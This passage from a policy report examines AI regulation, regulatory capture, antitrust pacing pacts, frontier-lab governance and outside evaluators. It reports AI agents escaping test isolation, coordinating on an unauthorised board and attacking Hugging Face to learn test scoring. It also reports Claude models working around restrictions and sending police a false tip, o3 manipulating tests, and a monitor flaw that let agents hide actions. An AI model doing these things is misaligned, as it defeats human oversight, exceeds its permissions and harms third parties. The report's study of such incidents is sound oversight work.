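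President Trump refused and, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, asked when the leaders of any industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. They probably never have, but this regulation need not bankrupt anyone, and the Chicago meatpackers benefited from the regulation of their industry.

### Can the leaders slow down alone?

Sacks, who now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, replied on 13 September in a post that Townhall (2026) reproduces. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and say their lead is growing, and that they can slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models scare them. He thought they had commercial reasons to slow down anyway, since a serious cyberattack by one of their products would expose them to huge liability claims, and customers prefer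 predictable models. If they made their preferred regulation a condition of slowing down, he would consider it another attempt at regulatory capture.

His challenge is fair, because a company that believes its own warnings should be willing to give something up. OpenAI had already paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold. Anthropic at first offered less. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out the only thing Anthropic promised to do by itself was let others watch. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei's concern is genuine but notes that he wasn't worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing.

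At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first main stage of building its next model, pretraining, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Hot Air's hostile commentary *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes the announcement. Amodei also claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. thezvi, a frequent critic of the company, replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't.

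So Sacks was right that the leaders can slow down by themselves, at least for a few weeks. Amodei wants a slowdown of a year or more, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the problem with that a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers would both rather slow down together than race. If one slows down alone, the other takes its customers and builds the dangerous model anyway. If one keeps going while the other slows down, it wins the market. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though they would rather slow down together.

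A leader can pause for about as long as its lead lasts before a competitor overtakes it. Anthropic and OpenAI may have some time to pause before everyone else catches up, but they are so close to each other that neither could pause for long alone. Sacks said they should agree not to build superintelligence. With only two companies at the front, an agreement is easier to reach than in most industries. However, he also told them to stop pretending that antitrust law stood in their way, and that law does restrict agreements between competitors to hold back their products.

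Five days after his post, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on the executives' public statements. They present Amodei's remarks about a waiver as a sign that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

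China makes the dilemma harder. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology, and how sure the players are that there is a prize to win. Both players can pause, both can race, both can want to pause but fear that the other will exploit it, or the leader can pause while the laggard sprints to catch up. Amodei fears the sprint, so he wants to restrict China's access to chips while American companies slow down. In the model, though, a greater fear of catastrophe stops the laggard from sprinting, and a shortage of chips doesn't.

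### A safety pact or a cartel?

Amodei wrote that the US government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be deeply suspicious of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, because together these would protect incumbents from challengers. The Indian Express reported that this was his personal opinion (*US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", according to the headline of Koenig (2026), *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

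Whether the companies need a waiver depends on what they want to agree on. The law firm Holland & Knight explains in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could treat a pact to slow development as an agreement to restrict output. Courts condemn the plainest agreements of this kind without weighing their benefits, and a safety motive would probably not save one. In 1978, for example, the Supreme Court struck down American engineers' rule against competing on price, although they argued that cheap bids would endanger the public. Competitors face less legal risk if they pay for safety research together and each decide separately how fast to develop their models.

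OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and needed no waiver. The talks seem to have concerned safety cooperation and not a general slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, so his statement may not contradict Amodei. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

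Two senators, Jim Banks and Adam Schiff, have proposed an exemption that covers only sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. It would separate safety from commercial advantage by letting companies warn one another without letting them agree on how fast to improve their products. Amodei's second step needs a broader exemption because it includes limits on the rate of progress.

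The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* gives the most developed version of the charge. It argues that frontier developers are losing money on the race to train bigger models, which gives them a pressing reason to want the savings from a joint slowdown. The article compares the embedded evaluators to American railways' published freight rates, which let cartel members see whether anyone was secretly undercutting the agreed price. Verification alone therefore can't prove good faith, since a cartel also wants to catch cheats. The argument about losses fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, which, according to Karpf, had just had two profitable quarters in a row.

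However, the terms Amodei has published differ from those of an ordinary cartel. He does not propose fixing prices or dividing up customers, and the evaluators would come from outside the companies. More importantly, a slowdown protects the leaders only if it also binds their followers. If it binds only the leaders, it helps everyone behind them catch up.

That makes the definition of "frontier" the most important term of any pact. Rules that apply above a fixed level of capability will cover more and more companies behind the leaders over time, including some whose models are no longer dangerous by current standards. If the rules apply only to the few most capable models at any moment, challengers can improve freely until they catch up. Sacks complained that Anthropic and OpenAI want evaluators to police competitors who aren't at the frontier. Amodei wrote about regulating all American frontier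 companies, which would include Google and SpaceXAI but not a start-up with a modest model. A threshold that moved with the frontier would address Sacks's complaint with little loss of safety, provided that someone still watched for dangerous models below it.

### What researchers have found

Several researchers have looked for capture more systematically, and most of what they found suggests that it leads to weak rules. Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for the 2024 study *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts worried mainly that industry influence would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some aims at the expense of others. They were less concerned about rules that shut out rivals. Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and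 the capture of academic research in ten. These are opinions from a small sample, and they predate the campaign for a slowdown, but the experts knew the policy world firsthand.

In their 2025 paper on safety practices as tools of legal influence, Yew and Judge describe two ways a company can use its own precautions against regulators. It can use a technique such as encryption or synthetic data to argue that an existing law doesn't apply to its activities. Or it can point to its evaluations and alignment work to steer legislators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. Neither method keeps competitors out. Their legal and conceptual argument shows how companies can use these methods, but doesn't measure how often they do.

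Conrad Stosz, a former head of CAISI, sees something similar in the September campaign. He told the Associated Press, in a story the Los Angeles Times ran as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, that the companies want to write their own auditing terms and choose their own evaluators, and aren't asking for more oversight from the government agency equipped to provide it. Stosz now works for one of those evaluators, so he is criticising an arrangement that could bring his employer business. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, fears that the companies' talk of danger will exhaust public demand for action without leading to any.

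In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (November 2026) tested one way a company might capture regulators, which is by swamping officials with technical evidence that nobody else can match. They collected 13,698 comments about AI from people and organisations to US federal agencies. After removing the shortest comments, duplicates and form letters, they had 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules or requests for information. They used a language model to extract every citation and checked the results against 107 documents they had annotated by hand. They then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length.

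Businesses supplied less evidence than most other commenters. Comments from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Many organisations cited their own work, though 38 of the 779 commenters produced 55% of these citations. Businesses cited their own work no more than others did, but 64% of their self-citations were to papers that had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities.

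Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies control the information regulators see. The results for trade associations slightly complicate that conclusion, because these groups often speak for the same companies and cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. Citation counts also don't show whether a commenter wanted strict or weak rules, or whether officials listened. Companies have better routes to influence, including lobbying, the press and testimony to Congress. Tran and colleagues see a contradiction between the industry's calls for evidence-based policy and how little evidence it offers, and they suspect that those calls are sometimes a way to delay regulation.

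### The accusers' interests

Most of the people who accuse AI companies of gatekeeping have money at stake too. Nvidia sells chips used to train AI models, so a slowdown could cut its sales, and export controls already limit its business in China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly rebuked Amodei in 2025 for supporting those controls. In 2026 he told Trump that there had been excessive alarm about AI and that companies could choose to pace themselves. Aidan Gomez, who called the waiver the latest attempt by incumbents to shape regulation, runs Cohere, a smaller competitor. When LeCun made the accusation against developers of closed models, he worked for Meta, which was giving its models away. The July 2026 letter defending open weights came from Microsoft and 234 other companies, many of which sell chips, cloud computing or services that people use with open models.

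The critics could still be right. A competitor is often the first to notice an exclusionary rule, and Gomez knows better than most what compliance would cost a company of Cohere's size. But the amendment test applies to them as well. Andreessen Horowitz said it was defending start-ups, yet it kept fighting SB 1047 even though the bill exempted any developer that hadn't spent $100 million on training a model or $10 million on modifying one. The firm argued that start-ups build on large open models and would suffer if Meta stopped publishing them. That is a valid point, but it is an objection to applying the rules to Meta.

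Arguments from innovation and from China can also be so general that they count against any rule. Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax" meant to help China, and he cites the race with China as his reason for refusing a slowdown. If that reason is good enough, it rules out a cheap testing requirement as well as an expensive one. Chinese state media also make the gatekeeping charge. Global Times described Amodei's proposals as an attempt to hold China back through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei, too, cites China when he argues for export controls that would also help Anthropic.

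### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies that want fewer rules have spent more on lobbying. Federal disclosures show that Meta spent about $26 million in 2025 and Nvidia nearly $5 million, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Meta lobbies on much besides AI, so its total overstates the difference. Anthropic's spending grew faster than OpenAI's, from $720,000 in 2024.

Campaign donations show more clearly where donors stand on AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes separate state AI laws, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored New York's frontier AI law. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The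 New York Times reported that month that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections.

These totals end before the November 2026 elections, and spending doesn't prove influence. But they are hard to reconcile with the theory that large AI companies are united behind strict rules. OpenAI's chief executive has endorsed a slowdown, while its president has helped pay for the campaign against state regulation.

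### Intent and effect

Nobody has produced an internal document or a witness showing that a frontier developer invented or exaggerated a danger to keep out competitors. Anthropic warned of risks early, supported laws that bind it and delayed some of its own work. This fits sincere concern fairly well, but it also fits a company that has found a profitable way to be cautious. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require the whole industry to adopt practices that Anthropic has already introduced. The two explanations differ mainly in what Anthropic would do if safety became very expensive, and a six-week delay isn't a hard enough test to tell them apart. The evidence of self-interest is stronger for OpenAI, because its requests have changed with its commercial position.

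There is even less evidence that safety laws have excluded rivals. SB 1047 never took effect. California's transparency law has applied for less than a year and New York's has yet to take effect, so it is too early to check whether developers cluster below the revenue threshold. The US government did force frontier models off the market in June 2026, but Anthropic was the company that lost sales.

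A reputation for safety could help incumbents even without any law. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research company PitchBook, told the Associated Press that leading developers are protecting themselves from competition by presenting themselves as the safest bet for investors and chip suppliers. If their models are safer, that is ordinary competition on quality. But if investors can't tell how safe each model is, a small developer with an equally safe one may struggle to raise money. Affordable independent tests would then help it more than the absence of rules.

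There is better evidence that AI companies use their influence to keep rules mild and close to their existing practices than that they use safety to shut out rivals. OpenAI lobbied to soften the AI Act, Anthropic's amendments weakened SB 1047, and California then enacted a law that largely follows the developers' own practices. Two current proposals still carry a serious risk of shutting out rivals. An antitrust waiver that covered limits on training could let the leading companies decide how fast trailing rivals may improve, and a broad crackdown on distillation could take away one of the cheapest ways for a smaller developer to catch up.

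## Can AI companies be trusted to police themselves?

AI companies tend to use their influence to keep the law lenient, which leaves most safety decisions to them. So it matters a great deal how well they make those decisions.

### The case for the companies

A developer controls how a new model is trained and has access to it weeks or months before anyone else. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, was working on a version of Claude with a secret goal so he could test whether a standard training method would remove the deception. An inspector who can only send questions to a finished model can't run that kind of experiment.

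Developers can also move faster than governments. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as slow and writes that, in four years, AI went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Congress passed no law on frontier models in that time.

Companies also risk lawsuits and lost customers if their products cause harm. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that OpenAI faces several wrongful death lawsuits over ChatGPT. But a court can't collect more than a company owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives a company little extra reason to prevent disasters larger than one that would bankrupt it. Amodei himself rejects the idea that liability is enough to ensure safety.

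Anthropic also makes an argument it calls the "race to the top". If one leading developer adopts a good practice, job candidates and customers start to prefer that company, and its rivals have to copy the practice to compete. In a November essay quoted by thezvi, Amodei writes that when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice.

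There is some evidence that AI companies can be trusted to police themselves. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both published their own by May 2024. Within a day of Dario Amodei's proposal, Sam Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators.

The objection is that Anthropic has to build frontier models to set this example, which gives everyone else another competitor to beat. According to thezvi, Anthropic pushes other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He adds that it could set the same example from second place. He also thinks Anthropic's standards are far too low, and if so, there is little to gain from others copying them.

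Nobody can say how much slower AI would have advanced without Anthropic. But the "race to the top", in which AI companies copy each other's safety practices, seems to work best for practices that do little harm to a company's business. A company can let outside evaluators test its models without losing customers, but it may lose the market if it copies a rival's long release delay.

### Safety frameworks

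A safety framework is a document in which a developer says which capabilities it considers dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them. Its core is a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, the developer will not release it without stronger safeguards.

AI companies' risk management frameworks are often vague, and Karnofsky (2024) defends this in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*. He argues that mature risk management could take decades to develop, so companies should publish rough commitments early and improve them, as they do with their products. He suggests that critics should ask how often a company revises its framework and whether it settles the questions it has left open.

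Revising a safety framework is sensible as long as the revisions improve it. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* (Provos, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic separated the safeguards it would pursue alone from stronger ones that it said needed industry-wide or government action.

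Both companies were being realistic, because a developer that stops alone may lose the market to a less careful one. But under the revisions, a company will take its most expensive precautions only if its competitors take them too, even when the danger has appeared. In June 2026, Anthropic offered to slow down on the condition that every rival did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects to this kind of condition, calling the offer a pledge that Anthropic will never have to keep because one rival will always refuse.

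California's law requires large developers to publish a framework, which should make their promises harder to drop. Anthropic responded by writing a separate compliance framework for the state and keeping its own policy. thezvi takes this as proof that a company will write one document for the law and another for real use. The state can presumably enforce only the compliance framework.

### Who can overrule the chief executive?

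A safety framework is of little use if the person who wants to release a model can ignore it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to prevent this by giving people without a financial interest in the company some power over the board.

OpenAI was the first to try policing itself, through a nonprofit board that controlled the company and had no duty to increase profits. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had lost its confidence. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was chief executive again five days after his dismissal, after pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees who held valuable shares, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*.

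In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (May 2026), Fried and Reiter criticise the idea of letting self-appointed guardians overrule investors. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could protect the ice cream maker's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of Ben & Jerry's Israeli partner. Unilever lost billions in market value in the boycotts that followed, then overrode the directors and gave the partner the rights permanently. In Fried's view, OpenAI's board also achieved the opposite of what it wanted, because Altman stayed while the directors and many of the researchers who worried most about safety left.

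Two failures are a small sample, and Fried and Reiter are as concerned with investors as with the mission. But what happened at OpenAI could happen at any AI company. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but it lost because the staff could take their knowledge to a competitor, which no voting rule prevents.

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions that affect safety. However, nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board, so mostly the same people would be making the decisions and vetoing them. Fried told Gioino that Altman had picked the current board, and that the directors are no more constrained than they were in 2023. The state attorneys general who approved the restructuring still require the Foundation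 to focus on safety, and this is the firmest part of the arrangement because it comes from public officials.

Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trust would elect one of five directors at first and three later. Anthropic's filing to go public, in October 2026, combines the trust with control by the seven co-founders. *Anthropic IPO* (Financial Express) sets out the share classes, which give each group different powers.

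| Group | What it controls | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | Generally no vote on other matters |
| Seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors | One vote each in deciding how to use it |
| Public shareholders | The other 49.9% | Can't outvote the founders |
| Employees | Votes on certain limited matters | No general vote through these shares |
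| Strategic partners, such as Google and Amazon | Nothing in ordinary votes | Shares generally gain a vote if sold to an unrelated buyer |

Anthropic's trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to act through the directors it elects. Before the filing, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could abolish the trust, which Fried liked because trustees who can lose their power won't go too far. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them, as OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive in 2023.

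The filing has other signs of founder control. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from needing a fully independent committee to nominate directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister, on that committee. The members of the board's safety and risk committee are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official. Both should know how to run an oversight committee, but neither is known for work on AI.

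The structure protects Anthropic well against shareholders who want it to cut corners, but much less if the founders misjudge a danger, which is the case a guardian most needs to cover.

### The White House Accord

Six companies signed an accord on 29 September 2026 that adds three layers of checking to each company's own controls: an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

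*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that the signatories had adopted several of the practices before they signed, and that the controls don't always work. The other three layers could improve on that. An auditor might find a weak control before a model exploits it, and a director who has read the report will find it harder to claim ignorance.

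But every layer reports to somebody inside the company. If an auditor finds a serious flaw and the board accepts it, nothing in the accord stops the release. The accord also has no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. A company that ignored it might still worry about annoying an administration that had forced Anthropic's models offline in June, though no rules govern that threat. The signatories will also meet regularly to write common standards, so a group of mostly incumbents could define good practice for everyone else.

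### Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too dangerous to sell to the public. The company said Mythos could find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maintainers), including some that had survived decades of scrutiny. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organisations it chose so that they could secure their software before attackers had a similar model.

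This is one of the clearest cases of a company acting as guardian. Anthropic judged the danger, chose the precaution and decided who got access, and no law required any of it. An organisation that Anthropic left out had no right of appeal, even if it ran the same vulnerable software as one that got in. Despite the restriction, an unauthorised group got access to the model on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches.

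In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. These findings support the decision to restrict the model, since attackers need working exploits. They give less support to Project Glasswing, because defenders mainly need to find flaws so they can fix them.

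Provos, who builds open-source security tools, is more sceptical. He got results similar to Anthropic's from older Claude models and from GLM 5.1, an open-weight model, by running them inside a system that generates and tests hypotheses about a flaw and remembers the results. He then used GLM 5.2 to build a complete demonstration attack on QEMU, a program that runs virtual computers. He thinks the system around the model matters more than the model, so blocking one model achieves little. His experiments show that Mythos was not unique, but not that the other models performed as well or needed as little expert help.

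Provos also accuses Anthropic of changing its story. In June, Amazon researchers got past the safeguards on Fable 5, the version of Mythos for general use, and US export controls took both models offline. Anthropic then stressed that weaker models could reproduce what the researchers had found. Provos argues that the capability was the same as in April, and that only its usefulness to Anthropic's policy argument had changed. This isn't quite fair, because the researchers had obtained only one exploit and several minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic could consistently say that Mythos was dangerous and that these findings were not. But both assessments suited the company, and customers had no official judgement to compare them with.

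Critics also saw the decision to withhold Mythos as marketing, and saying that a product is too powerful to sell is a good way to advertise it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation* that Anthropic said at the end of May it would release Mythos within weeks, just as new funding made the company more valuable than OpenAI. However, Amodei says that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Four months without general sales is an expensive way to advertise, and given Epoch's findings, the delay was probably more than marketing.

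When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June, it did not disclose the limits it had set on AI research. Such limits may slow dangerous self-improvement, but they can also hold back customers who compete with Anthropic, and customers can't object to limits they don't know about.

### Failures of control

Hugging Face at first reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems in July 2026. The intruders turned out to be a crowd of OpenAI's agents, which the company had been putting through a test of hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on a board nobody had authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. (Hugging Face analysed the attack with an open-weight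 model, after commercial ones refused to help.)

OpenAI disclosed in August that the model had bypassed the barrier meant to keep it off the internet. Companies should be best at preventing such failures because they build both the agents and the barriers, as OpenAI did here. The failure happened during testing, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have prevented it. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

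Other companies had the same problem as OpenAI. According to Infosecurity Magazine, by the end of September Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident. In October Anthropic published a longer review of Claude's unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, which they marked as spam.

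Anthropic called the impact minimal and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It deserves some credit for investigating and publishing. But a company that polices itself also decides when its victims find out. The police learned of the false tip about two months late and called the delay unacceptable.

Some of the people closest to AI companies' safety work have quit. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to.

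Resignations are weak evidence about a company as a whole, because we hear less from those who stay, but they do show a limit to the race to the top. Competition for staff is meant to reward the safer company, as when Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But Coxon thought neither company was acting responsibly, and competition between the two can't do much to fix that.

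### Voluntary delays

Anthropic's most visible sacrifice is delaying the start of its next model's pretraining from November 2026 to January 2027. Mynavi News reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. Small-scale research continues. Anthropic says it will wait longer if security and alignment haven't improved enough by January.

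The company is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, though safety and security research is exempt. The wait is meant to give human researchers time to study each model before it helps build the next one.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check either promise, because only Anthropic knew the original training date and only Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. The article adds that Anthropic had disclosed the delay in October as a risk to investors, a month before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. That disclosure also makes the delay more credible, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and even Tech Trenches concludes that something was postponed.

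It is harder to judge how much the delay cost Anthropic. The company released new models on schedule in September and November, and its shares rose about 7% on the day the delay made headlines, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day. Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Comparing that with Anthropic's own 14 days gives a rough idea of how cautious he thinks the company can be when its competitors don't have to wait.

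Besides pausing the training of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI has shifted computing power to safety. Computing power is among a developer's scarcest resources, so this is a real sacrifice, but OpenAI can reverse it at any time. On 30 November the company also said it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, but its statement includes no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement.

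### What self-policing can do alone

Companies are good at safety work that needs speed and inside knowledge. They can find a flaw in their own model and patch it, or withdraw the model, without asking anyone. A company ahead of its competitors can also hold back a dangerous product for a few months. Any sensible system would leave these tasks to companies.

AI companies can't bind a competitor, and they have trouble keeping a promise that becomes expensive. They also judge their own failures poorly. thezvi doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that xAI, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI or Google would find hard to game if they chose to. Amodei himself wrote in November that self-regulation by big technology companies is not "a complete solution" and that nobody should trust it to be one. He wants the government to be able to block models that fail safety standards.

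In October, a draft bill that Anthropic's lobbyists had been promoting in Congress became public. It would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state rules on risk disclosure and incident reporting, though an Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would revise that part.

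Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with many of the proposals in Amodei's essay but thinks Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions", as Common Dreams reports. He suggests that someone write the strong bill the essay describes, so that Anthropic has to support or oppose it in public. He predicts that the company will keep fighting strong laws, but says he would love to be wrong.

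## Are outside evaluators independent enough to check the companies?

Outside evaluators could tell the public about failures that a company would rather keep quiet, but so far each developer chooses its own evaluators, decides what they can see and has some control over what they publish.

### What evaluators can see

Anyone can test a released model by sending it requests. This may show that the model helps with a dangerous task, but by then the public has access to it too. The tester also can't see how the developer trained its model or how the model behaves inside the company.

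Testing before release catches some problems earlier. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and the tests of GPT-5 covered areas including deception, hacking and laboratory planning. Evaluators can get little time, as METR did with OpenAI's o3 in 2025. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR found that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its favour, and warned that testing capabilities before release isn't enough to manage the risk.

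Evaluators learn more when they can see a company's internal records. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning. By reading that text, evaluators can discover that a model behaved well only because it recognised a test.

An evaluator inside the company can also ask employees about what the records leave out. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they saw internal code and spoke to some technical staff, but OpenAI staff accompanied them and their devices never left the building. They found a flaw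 that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes.

Even an evaluator with a desk and a company laptop can't stop a release. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. A bank examiner works for an agency that can penalise the bank, while METR can only publish its findings.

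### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, it gives evaluators access to that information, and they report their conclusions. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

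OpenAI announced agreements with four groups in November. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, has the most detailed published terms.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four agreed claims about whether models undermine human control |
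| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| Kept back | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in categories set in advance | Apollo publishes its conclusions; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence and ask for delays |
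| Discussing redactions | METR can say whether they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

The biggest difference is who decides what to investigate. METR can look into an incident at Anthropic that nobody expected when the agreement began, but Apollo has to stay within the claims, models and periods it agreed with OpenAI, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can't publish something worrying it hears from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, and OpenAI has promised not to hide evidence merely because it is unfavourable.

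The other three agreements are even narrower. thezvi quotes OpenAI's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), a smaller job than the broad survey it had proposed. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models used only internally. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. As thezvi points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

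In September, Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also called the terms a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The agreements are useful pilots, but they give evaluators less access than Altman promised.

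Anthropic gives METR better terms than it gives its other evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report but needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in a middle tier will be able to publish without approval.

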